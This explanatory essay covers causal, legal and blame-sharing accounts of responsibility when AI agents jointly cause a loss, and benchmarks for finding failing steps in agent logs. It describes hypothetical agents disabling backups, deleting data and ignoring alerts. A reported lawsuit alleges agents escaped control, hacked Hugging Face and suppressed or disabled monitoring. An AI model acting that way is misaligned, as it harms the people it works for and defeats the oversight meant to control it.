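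More computing does not help if the investigator cannot recover the noise. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic had to infer it from the trajectory, their estimates were often inexact even with enough steps to solve each inferred case. Frequencies are not enough to identify the cause either. Suppose B deletes the volume in 30% of runs when the disk is full and in 30% when it is nearly empty. In one model, B would delete the volume in the same runs whether the disk was full or nearly empty, so the full disk never makes a difference. In another, the runs are different, and every deletion on a full disk happens because the disk is full. Both models fit the data perfectly. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume a class of models that excludes some of the odder possibilities.

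### Primary causes in a sequence of actions

A different approach relies on the order of events. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) starts from an earlier definition in the situation calculus, a logic that represents history as a sequence of named actions. An action is the *primary cause* of an effect if the effect was false just before the action, became true with it and stayed true until the end of the sequence. Earlier actions that made the primary cause possible, or made it produce the effect, are indirect causes.

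B's deletion is then the primary cause of the loss, and A's switching off backups is an indirect cause, which matches the distinction between a trigger and an enabling action. If the disk fault comes first, it is the primary cause. Of A and A2, only the one that acted first is an indirect cause, because backups had already stopped when the other acted. An investigator with an ordered record of actions could apply this account much more easily than an account that requires searching through alternative histories.

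However, it handles omissions badly, because it allows only actions to be causes and so excludes C. It can also count repairs as causes. In one of Khan and colleagues' examples, a nuclear plant's cooling system fails, somebody fixes it and it fails again. The repair is an indirect cause of the final failure, because a system that is already broken cannot fail. By the same logic, an engineer who switched the backup on again would be an indirect cause of the loss if another agent later switched it off. For effects that build up continuously, such as a rising core temperature, Khan and colleagues offer two definitions of primary cause and prove them equivalent. One allows a modified but-for test, which removes the cause together with any actions it preempted.

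### When a cause is also a harm

A's action caused free disk space as well as lost data, and the definitions above treat both simply as outcomes. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. They compare the action $a$ with a *default action* $\bar{a}$. For outcomes that we can list, the harm is

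$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

Here $x$ is the background, $y$ is what happened, $y^*$ is what might have happened under the default, and $U$ is how good the result is for the person. Because of the maximum, only cases in which the default would have been better count as harm. A matching formula for benefit counts the cases in which the default would have been worse, and the expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action taken and the default.

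The main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both have an 80% survival rate, so survival rates alone don't show that the second is more harmful. Compared with no treatment, the first does no harm, since anyone who dies after it would have died anyway. The second has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered untreated.

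In the backup example, the company gained 1 from the free space and lost 100 with its data, for a total of −99. How much of that is harm by A depends on the default action, and on what would have followed from it:

| Default action | What would have followed | Company's total | Harm by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leaves the backup on and frees no space | B's deletion is recoverable | 0 | 99 |
| A leaves the backup on and frees space another way | B's deletion is recoverable | 1 | 100 |
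| A never takes the task, and nobody else does | B's deletion is recoverable | 0 | 99 |
| A never takes the task, and another agent switches off the backup | The data are lost | −99 | 0 |

If the default is that A never takes the task, and another agent would then have done the same thing with probability $q$, A's harm is $99(1-q)$. At $q = 0.8$ it is only 19.8. A company that runs many interchangeable agents could use this default to argue that none of them does much harm. Richens and colleagues address this by calculating the *direct* harm, which ignores the action's effect on what other agents do, so A's direct harm is 99 whatever $q$ is.

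The definition does not include a rule for choosing the default. The appendices to *Counterfactual harm* (2022) treat the default as part of the question, so whoever asks the question supplies it, and duties often suggest what it should be. If guidelines require a doctor to treat a patient and the doctor does nothing, the natural default is treatment, and the doctor has done harm. A bystander with no duty of care who does nothing has merely failed to help. The same distinction separates C, whose default is answering the alert, from the accountant, whose default is leaving the server alone.

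Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) object in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* that comparing an action with a default can hide harm. If a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible reaction, the obvious default is the treatment the doctor gave, which makes the harm zero. A's harm would also be zero if switching off backups were the company's usual way to free space. *Counterfactual harm* replies that the default is only a baseline, so we can compare the treatment with no treatment even if no good doctor would have withheld it.

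Beckers and colleagues instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below that level and taking the action rather than some alternative is an actual cause of that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse. Suppose the company could expect to keep its data. Then A harmed it even if another agent was ready to switch off the backup, because we can hold that agent's inaction fixed, as with the disk fault.

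This definition handles omissions less well. The default utility belongs to the outcome, not to anyone's conduct, so if the model includes the accountant's inaction, then by this definition the accountant harmed the company too. In a counterexample from *Counterfactual harm*, an officer does not try to save a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. The definition lets us hold the second sniper's inaction fixed, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though no rescue could have succeeded. C would be in the officer's position if A checked the job every night and would have switched it off again.

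The alternatives in the model matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its passenger, Bob, to avoid hitting a stationary car, which would have injured him more severely. If those are the only options, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. If it could also have alerted Bob, and he is right that he would then have avoided both the fence and the stationary car, the harm was strict. Likewise, if a full disk would have cost the company 150, A's action was not strictly harmful compared with doing nothing, but it was strictly harmful if A could have deleted temporary files instead.

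## How should responsibility be divided between the hazard's creator and its trigger?

A, B and C each caused the loss of the database, because a different choice by any one of them would have saved it. Knowing this is little help to a company that wants to recover its loss of 100, or to an engineer deciding what to repair first. Causation is all or nothing, so dividing responsibility requires another measure.

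### Counting the changes needed

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define an action's *degree of responsibility* for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that action alone. An action that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes would have to change before any one voter could decide the result, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has a degree of 1.

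In the backup example, A's choice makes the difference without any other change, so $k = 0$ and A's degree of responsibility is 1. The same holds for B and C. The degrees can add up to 3 because they are not shares of a total.

Now add agent A2, which disconnected the backup store, and leave C out to keep the example small. The loss is then

$$L = B \land (A \lor A_2).$$

Leaving the job on would have saved nothing while the store was disconnected. A's choice would have been decisive with one other change, reconnecting the store, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. A2's is also 1/2, and B's is still 1. Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which allows this kind of hypothetical change, so A and A2 each count as a cause here, not just as parts of a joint cause.

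Chockler and Halpern suggest using the measure to test fault tolerance, since it helps find weak points. If three independent copies of the data exist, each has a degree of 1/3 for the data's survival, and the company can lose any two. If only one copy exists, its degree is 1, which should concern an engineer because losing that copy would mean losing the data.

The definition is less good at comparing conduct. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) calls it "admittedly a naive definition" and considers variants, such as halving the degree with each extra change or giving some changes more weight. Oddly, the degree falls when an agent does more to cause the same harm. If A had switched off the job, disconnected the store and deleted the store's password, any one of which would have stopped the backups, each action's degree would be 1/3. The 2022 work on actual causes by Triantafyllou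 and colleagues includes a family of measures under which an agent cannot reduce its degree by adding to the number of its own actions that would have to change. These measures also account for how many causes an agent takes part in.

### Splitting a fixed loss

A bill for 100 needs shares that add up to 100. The usual tool is the *Shapley value*, from the theory of cooperative games. Imagine that the parties correct their behaviour one at a time in a random order, and credit the rescue of the data to whoever's correction achieves it. A party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

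$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $N$ is the set of $n$ parties, and $v(S)$ is the loss that the group $S$ could have prevented with everyone else's actions unchanged.

With A, B and C, whoever goes first saves the data. Each goes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 1/3. With A, A2 and B, B's correction saves the data unless A and A2 have both gone before, which happens in two of the six orders, so B gets 2/3. A's correction saves the data only in the order A2, A, B, so A gets 1/6. A2 also gets 1/6, by the same reasoning.

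Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared the Shapley value with several alternatives. They were dividing the average shortfall of a team's policies and not the cost of a single accident, but the arithmetic carries over. *Marginal contribution* charges each agent with whatever it could have prevented alone. The *Banzhaf index* averages an agent's contribution over all groups of the other agents, with equal weight on each group. *Max-efficient rationality* assigns as much blame as it can without charging any group more than that group could have prevented. Applied to the loss of 100, they give:

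| Method | A, B, C | A, A2, B |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 16.7, 16.7, 66.7 |
| Marginal contribution | 100, 100, 100 | 0, 0, 100 |
| Banzhaf index | 25, 25, 25 | 25, 25, 75 |
| Max-efficient rationality | any split of 100 | 0, 0, 100 |

The Banzhaf index gives shares that add up to 75 in one case and 125 in the other. Max-efficient rationality assigns no responsibility to A and A2, although together they left the data unprotected. The Shapley value is the only method under which the shares always add up to the loss, equal contributors get equal shares, and each agent's share depends only on its own contributions and never falls when they grow.

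Dividing responsibility by Shapley value has a drawback if the shares are meant to improve behaviour, because an agent can attract more blame by doing better. Suppose the company's result is 10 if agent A sends copies to a working store, 0 if A sends them to a broken one, and 1 if A makes a partial local copy instead. Agent D is supposed to maintain the store but has left it broken. If A keeps sending copies there, the Shapley shares of the shortfall are 0.5 for A and 9.5 for D. If A switches to local copies, the company's result rises from 0 to 1, but A's share rises to 4.5 and D's falls to 4.5, because repairing the store would now help only if A also went back to using it.

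The shares also depend on how we count the parties. In the A2 case, A and A2 together carry 1/3 of the loss. If one company runs both and we count it as a single party, its share is 1/2. A company could therefore reduce its share by giving two agents the work of one.

### What the agent knew

Neither measure considers whether anyone could have seen the loss coming. For this, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected its action to have:

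$$\text{blame} = \sum_{s} \Pr(s) \times \text{degree of responsibility in } s.$$

The sum runs over the situations $s$ that the agent considered possible before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

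Suppose that A, before switching off the job, thought there was a 95% chance of no loss, a 4% chance of a loss that this backup alone would have prevented, and a 1% chance of a loss in which a second fault had also stopped the backups. A's degree of blame is

$$0.95 \times 0 + 0.04 \times 1 + 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.045.$$

B's degree of blame depends on what we think B ought to have known. If B was 99% sure that a backup existed, its degree of blame relative to that belief is 0.01. If we think B should have listed the backups first, it would have known there were none, and its degree of blame is 1. Chockler and Halpern make the same point about a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects. The doctor may not have known about them, but a lawyer will argue that a doctor should have. Halpern notes that legal theories differ over whether the relevant knowledge is what a person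 knew beforehand, should have known, or knew afterwards. He cites *Causation in the Law* by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, the standard work on the subject.

A low degree of blame does not excuse a bad decision. A's degree of blame is 0.045, which multiplied by a loss of 100 comes to 4.5, while A gained only 1. Anyone who creates or ignores a hazard with a rare trigger will have a similarly low score. The definition also leaves out the agent's intentions and alternatives, as Chockler and Halpern acknowledge, so the score is not a moral judgment.

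### Effects that pass through other agents

A's action may have worked partly by changing what B and C did. If so, A's deployer can object that it should not answer for other agents' choices. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, gave a way to measure this part of an effect. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, then showed how to divide the whole effect. Their method compares three runs with the same underlying luck:

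1. In the actual run, the outcome is $Y_0$.
2. In the counterfactual run, one action is different and everyone responds to the change. The outcome is $Y_1$.
3. In the mixed run, the action stays as it really was, but every later agent does what it would have done in the counterfactual run. The outcome is $Y_m$.

The *total counterfactual effect* of changing the action is the expected value of $Y_1 - Y_0$. The *total agent-specific effect* is the expected value of $Y_m - Y_0$, which isolates the difference that later agents' choices make. The *reverse state-specific effect* is the expected value of $Y_m - Y_1$, and it measures what would happen if we kept those choices but undid the action's influence on the state. The theorem is

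$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_1] - Y_0}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[Y_m] - Y_0}_{\text{through agents}} - \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}[Y_m] - \mathbb{E}[Y_1]\right)}_{\text{reverse state-specific}},$$

with every expectation taken given the actual run. The proof is short, because the mixed run cancels out.

In the main example, an AI system recommends treatments for a simulated patient with sepsis, and a clinician can override its recommendations. At step 10 the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of mechanical ventilation, and the patient's treatment eventually failed. If the clinician had instead given vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, the treatment would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 0.82. Of this, 0.374 comes from the change's effect on later decisions by the clinician and the AI, and 0.446 comes from its effect on the patient's condition.

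The effects through the clinician and the AI separately need not add up to their joint effect. In a test on 8,728 alternative actions, the discrepancy was as large as 95%. The 2024 paper therefore uses the Shapley value to divide the 0.374 between the two agents. If the clinician could not have been expected to predict the AI's response, we can subtract the AI's part, which leaves the clinician with 73.5% of the blame.

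In the backup example, suppose first that B would have deleted the volume whatever A did. In the mixed run, the backup job is off and B deletes the volume, so the data are lost and none of A's effect passes through other agents. Now suppose that B would have noticed a running backup job and left the volume alone. In the mixed run, the job is off but B spares the volume, so the data survive and, by the theorem, A's entire effect passes through B's response.

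That second answer is somewhat arbitrary, because when either of two routes is enough, the split depends on which one we consider first. Here, the backup would have saved the data even if B had deleted the volume. We could equally well use a mixed run in which A leaves the job on and B still deletes the volume. The two parts would again add up to the total, but the entire effect would then pass through the state.

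### Why records cannot settle a counterfactual

All these measures require knowing what would have happened otherwise. We can stipulate this in a five-variable example, but on a real server we have to infer it. Observed frequencies are generally not enough for that, as with B and the full disk.

A counterfactual quantity is *identifiable* if any two causal models with the same causal graph and the same observed frequencies give it the same value. Suppose a company assigns backups to its servers at random, and loses data on 10% of servers without backups and 2% of servers with them. One server without a backup loses its data. What is the chance that a backup would have saved the data?

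In one model, 2% of servers lose their data with or without a backup, and another 8% lose it only without one. If a server without a backup loses its data, the chance that a backup would have saved it is then 8 in 10, or 80%. In another model, 10% of servers lose their data only without a backup, and a different 2% lose it only with one, because the backup job fills the disk and corrupts the database. No server in this model would lose its data in both cases, so the chance is 100%. Both models match the frequencies the company observed, which were 10% without a backup and 2% with one.

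The random assignment does not help, because nobody can run the same server both with and without a backup. *Causal programming* (2018) makes the same point about patients in clinical trials. The problem is also common, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a proof that, for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

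An extra assumption can fill the gap. For example, if we assume that backups never cause a loss, the answer is 80%. Both papers on agent-specific effects use a broader assumption called *noise monotonicity*, under which, roughly, luck that improves the result of one action cannot worsen the result of another. Observed frequencies cannot refute this assumption, because any decision process of the kind they study fits some model that satisfies it. The figures of 0.374 and 0.446 depend on this assumption.

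Triantafyllou and colleagues accept that such assumptions often fail in practice and suggest calculating bounds instead. In the server example the bounds are 80% and 100%, which is precise enough for many purposes. For example, a civil court usually asks only whether something is more likely than not. When assignment is random, the lower bound exceeds 50% whenever losses are more than twice as common without a backup as with one.

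### How the law treats the later act

In law, when one person makes a harm possible and another person's later act contributes to it, the later act is an *intervening cause*. If it relieves the first person of liability, it is also a *superseding cause*. In an example that Halpern takes from Hart and Honoré, Anne negligently spills gasoline and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob was careless, Anne's spill is still a cause of the fire, but if he acted maliciously, the law treats the fire as his doing alone.

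Hart and Honoré's test is whether the later act was free, deliberate and informed. B did not know that the backup was missing, so its deletion was not informed and would not relieve A's deployer of responsibility. If an intruder who knew about the missing backup had deleted the volume to destroy the data, A's deployer would have a better argument, but it might still fail. Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, even a crime does not relieve someone whose conduct was negligent precisely because it exposed others to that crime. That rule could apply here because companies keep backups partly to protect against intruders.

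The harm must also be *foreseeable*. Yao (2026) argues in *Acting with AI* that language models strain this requirement, because neither the developer nor the user can predict the particular steps an agent will take. One reply is that a court can ask whether the general type of failure was foreseeable. Anyone could foresee, for example, that a database without a backup might one day be lost. This seems enough to establish that A's deployer should have taken care. Yao objects that this test doesn't tell a court how to divide fault among several parties who could all have foreseen the same type of failure.

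Some legal scholars prefer the *NESS test* to the but-for test for deciding causation. Under the NESS test, an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. A and A2 are each a cause by this test, as most people would expect. Switching off the job and deleting the volume were together sufficient for the loss, and switching off the job was necessary for the pair to be sufficient. The same is true of disconnecting the store and deleting the volume.

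The test is weaker when one event prevents another from taking effect. Halpern discusses Pamela, who drinks poisoned tea but is shot dead before the poison works. Poisoning the tea and drinking it look sufficient for death, so the poisoner appears to be a cause. Richard Wright, the test's main advocate, replies that they are sufficient only if Pamela was still alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that this relies on a definition of "sufficient" that the test does not provide. The test needs the same kind of fix when a disk fault destroys the volume a minute before B's command.

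C's inaction is a separate issue because the law generally imposes liability for an omission only on someone who had a duty to act, such as the doctor assigned to a patient. C's duty came from its role, but an AI agent cannot be sued, so the legal duty belongs to whoever agreed, probably by contract, to monitor the alerts.

Under *joint and several liability*, the victim can recover the entire 100 from any of the liable parties. That party can then claim contributions from the others, often according to their *comparative fault*. The first stage resembles a degree of responsibility of 1, which means that a party could have prevented the whole loss. The second resembles Shapley values, which divide the loss into shares that add up to the total. But courts also consider how badly each party behaved, so three equal shares would be at most a starting point.

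### Recent rules and a test case

Yao proposes using the log to classify each harmful step by whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals connects that goal to the step, whether the step was within the agent's permissions, and whether it crossed a high-risk boundary, such as an irreversible change, without confirmation. Yao compares an agent that pursued an authorized goal by unauthorized means to an independent contractor. A client who controls only the goal is usually not liable for the contractor's methods. A human contractor would bear the liability, but an AI agent has no money, so Yao assigns it to the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers. If the agent pursued a goal of its own, the developer would be strictly liable for a defective product.

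One of Yao's cases is an agent that a man had asked to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao's proposal works well here, because a large financial commitment is an obvious point at which to require confirmation. It works less well in the backup example. Under Yao's questions, B's deletion would require confirmation because it was irreversible, but the action by A that created the hazard probably would not. That action was a plausible means to an authorized goal, probably within A's permissions, and easy to reverse that day.

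California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves simply by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The European Union's revised product liability rules, Directive 2024/2853, cover software, including AI systems. They apply to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. Under the new directive, the maker of a defective A could not reduce its liability to the victim by arguing that B also contributed to the damage. But only individuals can claim, and the directive excludes data used for professional purposes, so the company in the backup example could not use it to recover the value of its customer records.

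A lawsuit in California may show how courts treat foreseeability. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. According to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026), the state argues that OpenAI's poor security practices made the attack "entirely foreseeable".

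The state relies on a pattern of earlier failures. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions during testing when agents had escaped its control, but had made only 27 public. If a court accepts this reasoning, it will judge foreseeability by the type of failure, not the exact sequence of events. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the complaint also cites OpenAI's October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That is a latent hazard much like the one A and C left. But OpenAI published the report after the July attack, so it is better evidence of a continuing risk than of what the company could have foreseen in July.

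OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but a challenge that every major laboratory has identified is harder to describe as unforeseeable. The state's claims are still allegations, and the case will not settle how to divide a loss among agents. The state is suing under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and it treats the conduct of all 700 agents as OpenAI's responsibility.

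### Who should pay

Holding the last actor responsible is simple because B's deletion is easy to find and happened just before the loss. But if a disk fault had destroyed the volume instead, no one would have been responsible under this rule. The rule also leaves A's deployer with a gain of 1 and no reason to stop switching off backups.

Holding the hazard's creator responsible solves that problem, but if A's deployer always pays, B's deployer has less reason to check for a backup and C's has less reason to answer alerts. Some hazards also have no obvious creator. GitLab's backups failed because two pieces of software had incompatible versions, and it would be hard to identify the action that caused the mismatch.

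The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing accident costs on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. Suppose A could have freed space another way at a cost of 2, B could have checked for a backup at a cost of 0.2, and C could have switched the job back on at a cost of 0.1. On Calabresi's view, C's deployer should pay. This approach is a sensible way to choose which defence to strengthen, and the cheapest defence sometimes belongs to an outsider, as with Railway's delay on deletions. As a rule for liability, it needs cost estimates that courts rarely have. It also relies on one defence working, which in this case is C, the agent that ignored the alert.

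The size of the payment matters as well as who makes it. For the company, switching off the backup is worthwhile only when the chance of the loss is below 1%. If A's deployer receives the gain of 1 and would pay a Shapley share of a third of the loss, it benefits from switching off the backup whenever that chance is below 3%. Charging A, B and C the full 100 each would give all three the right incentive, but would collect 300 for a loss of 100.

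A negligence rule largely avoids this dilemma. A party that took reasonable care pays nothing, so a party that is careless while the others are careful faces the full 100. But the rule works only if someone decides beforehand what reasonable care requires of each agent. Developers and operators are best placed to do so because they set the agents' permissions and instructions. They can also pay, which is a good reason to make them jointly liable to outside victims, such as customers whose records disappeared.

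They should divide the cost among themselves according to the duties each neglected, which probably leaves C's deployer with the largest share. B's share depends on whether a careful operator would have required a check before deleting a volume. If nobody had told A that backups were off limits, much of A's share belongs to whoever gave it permission to disable them.

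## Can the responsible step be found by reading the log?

To divide a loss among the people behind agents A, B and C, someone must first find out what each agent did. The main evidence is usually the log, which may record thousands of steps on a busy server. Since 2025, researchers have been testing whether a language model can use the log of a failed run to identify the step that went wrong, a task they call *failure attribution*.

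### The decisive step

The Who&When benchmark, which appeared in 2025, set the usual form of the task. It has 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which agents with different roles, such as planning, browsing the web and checking answers, take turns on one problem. An algorithm assembled some of the teams. People designed the others, whose runs are longer. For each run, human experts marked one *decisive step*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. If $\Delta_t = 1$ means that correcting step $t$ would have made the run succeed, the decisive step is

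$$t^* = \min\{t : \Delta_t = 1\},$$

and the responsible agent is the one that acted at $t^*$.

A language model then acts as judge and has to name both the responsible agent and the decisive step. The benchmark's creators tried three kinds of prompt. The *all-at-once* prompt contains the whole log. With the *step-by-step* prompt, the judge receives one more step at a time and says whether the decisive error has happened yet, until it answers yes. In *binary search*, the judge chooses which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. The best accuracy in 2025 was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

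### Accuracy since 2025

Scores on the same Who&When runs have risen. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods on them with a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and each method found the exact step in 30% to 36% of runs. The five include the three original prompts, so better models probably account for much of the rise.

The team's own benchmark is much harder. It has 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, from coding, travel planning, web browsing and other tasks. Nobody planted the errors, and people labelled every run. In half the runs, at least 48 more steps follow the error. The same five methods found the exact step in only 2.8% to 13.2% of these runs. Zhang and colleagues then built a method that summarizes the log in segments, retrieves the original text of suspicious steps and compares each one with the instruction the agent had received. It found the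 exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%, so most of its wrong answers were more than five steps off.

Naming the responsible agent is easier than finding the step, but the scores can make a judge look better than it is. The new method named the right role in 51.1% of runs. Always naming the role most often at fault for each type of task would have scored 40.3%, higher than any of the five older methods.

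Longer logs seem to be harder, although the evidence is mixed. All six methods did best on the shortest runs in LongRCA Bench, but accuracy did not fall steadily as runs got longer, and the long runs also involve different tasks. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (2026) suggests that one reason for the difficulty is that a model can stop searching too early. On 50 failed runs with a median of 286,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed causes and false ones. Its score rose to 0.608 when it was prompted to keep looking for evidence it had not examined.

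The choice of model matters less than one might expect. These are the step scores of five judges on 200 of the LongRCA runs:

| Judge | Whole log in one prompt | Zhang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3.5% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 28.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 30.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did more than twice as well as DeepSeek-V4-Flash with a single prompt, but the difference almost disappeared with the better method. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise found that larger models did not consistently do better on Who&When. One Qwen model did worse there than another a third its size.

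Training helps small models find the responsible step. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called AgentLocate. A judge proposes a step, three evaluators re-examine the log and vote, and the judge then trains on their feedback. In test runs from Who&When's algorithm-assembled teams, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters found 38.1% of the responsible steps after this training, compared with 19.0% with an ordinary prompt. GPT-4o reached 31.0% with the same training. The scores are all multiples of 1/42, which implies that the test had 42 runs and that the two trained models differed by only three.

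Access to the full log makes attribution much more accurate. Who&When's logs contain what agents wrote but not everything they read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs of three systems that includes each agent's prompt, the history it could see and the system's configuration. A judge that could search these full logs named the right agent in 66% of runs and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and configuration, it scored 54% and 17%. When it had the full logs and could also re-run the system from a suspected step, its step score rose to 33%. In the backup example, C's output alone would not show whether C ignored the alert or, as happened at GitLab, never received it.

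All these scores depend on human labels that could be wrong. *Who&When Pro*, a much larger successor to the original benchmark, avoids this by creating the failures. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly, inserts an error and lets the run continue. According to *ReCast* (2026), a run is kept only if it now fails, so the decisive step is the one that was changed. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs with 18 types of error. But the errors are artificial and the runs average only 7.5 steps, so it is a weak test of finding an old mistake in a long log. *DeFA* (2026) also reports that some of the runs have several acceptable answers, so the labels aren't always unique.

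### From a flat log to a causal graph

A log lists events in order, but an error spreads through the instructions and data that agents pass to one another. CHIEF, a method from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, tries to recover those connections before looking for the culprit. One of their examples is a search for a place within a five-minute walk. The planning agent states the condition at step 14, the browsing agent overlooks it at step 16, and the failure appears at step 19. CHIEF works through such a log in six stages, using a language model throughout:

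1. It divides the log into subtasks, using worked solutions to similar problems as a guide, and checks the division against the recorded steps.
2. For each agent in a subtask, it extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and got back.
3. It links subtasks, agents and steps. A link between steps records which output became a later input. The other links describe how a fault in one place would produce a visible problem in another.
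4. For each subtask, it writes a checklist of the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to verify and the criteria for success.
5. Starting with the last subtask and working backwards, it compares the results with the checklists. It then examines the agents in any subtask that falls short, and finally their individual steps.
6. It screens the suspects. A step that received good inputs and produced a bad output is at fault itself. Otherwise CHIEF follows the links back to where good data first became bad. If the agents were stuck in a loop, it blames the planner for repeating the same instruction, or the agent carrying out the plan if the planner had tried a new approach. It drops any error that a later step corrected.

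In the example, the browsing agent had received the condition, so CHIEF should stop at step 16.

CHIEF found the exact step in 52.0% of the runs from algorithm-assembled teams and 29.3% of those from human-designed teams, and named the right agent in about 77% of both. These are good scores for the Who&When benchmark. But CHIEF's worked solutions come from the same two collections of problems as the benchmark's tasks, so it may do worse where no similar solutions exist. Wang and colleagues call the last stage counterfactual, although the model only reasons about what a correction would have done and never re-runs anything.

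It would probably miss A even with the records of A, B and C in one log. The checklist for A's subtask would cover whether the disk had free space, and it did. The data links wouldn't lead from B back to A either, because B's delete command used nothing that A had produced. The connection between them was a job that had stopped running, and B never looked at that job.

### One culprit for three causes

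Suppose we join the three agents' records into one run. Each agent's step is a but-for cause of the loss, so all three steps have $\Delta_t = 1$. The definition breaks ties by choosing the earliest step, so only A's counts as decisive. This makes the answer unique but has little to do with how badly anyone behaved.

Chen and colleagues use a different definition, which changes the culprit. They define the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Read strictly, this definition picks out B's deletion, because someone could have restored the backup until then. But when a later agent is explicitly responsible for catching an error, they place the failure at the step where that agent misses its chance to catch it, which makes C the culprit.

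The original definition also has the but-for test's problem with joint causes. If agent A2 had also disconnected the backup store, only B's step would pass. If, in addition, a disk fault had destroyed the volume before B acted, no step would pass, so the failure would have no decisive step.

A single label can also lead engineers to the wrong repair. In the example, retraining A would leave C ignoring alerts, even though answering the alert was the easiest defence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that neglected warnings are common. In most of the 95 failed multi-agent runs it examined, the log already contained evidence that would have stopped the run, but nobody used it. An agent detected the problem in a third of the runs, but the response never removed the faulty state. AI tools helped annotate the runs, so the exact proportions are somewhat uncertain.

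*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) allows several steps to share the label. A step counts if it was an error given what came before, nobody corrected it later, and it contributed to the failure. This definition could include B and C but might leave out A, because the errors the paper lists are hallucinations, wrong tool calls and failures to handle a tool's error. A issued a valid command that did what A wanted.

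### Why annotators disagree

People often choose different steps too. When two annotators labelled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. Experts reconciled the differences afterwards.

People who read the same log can disagree about which step caused a failure, partly because they have different ideas of what the agents should have done. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experienced AI engineers to mark every step that led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one engineer, 56.1% were marked by only one and 16.2% by all three. In one of the paper's examples, one analyst expects the agents to start with a web search and another would accept starting with code, so the first blames a step that the second considers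 reasonable.

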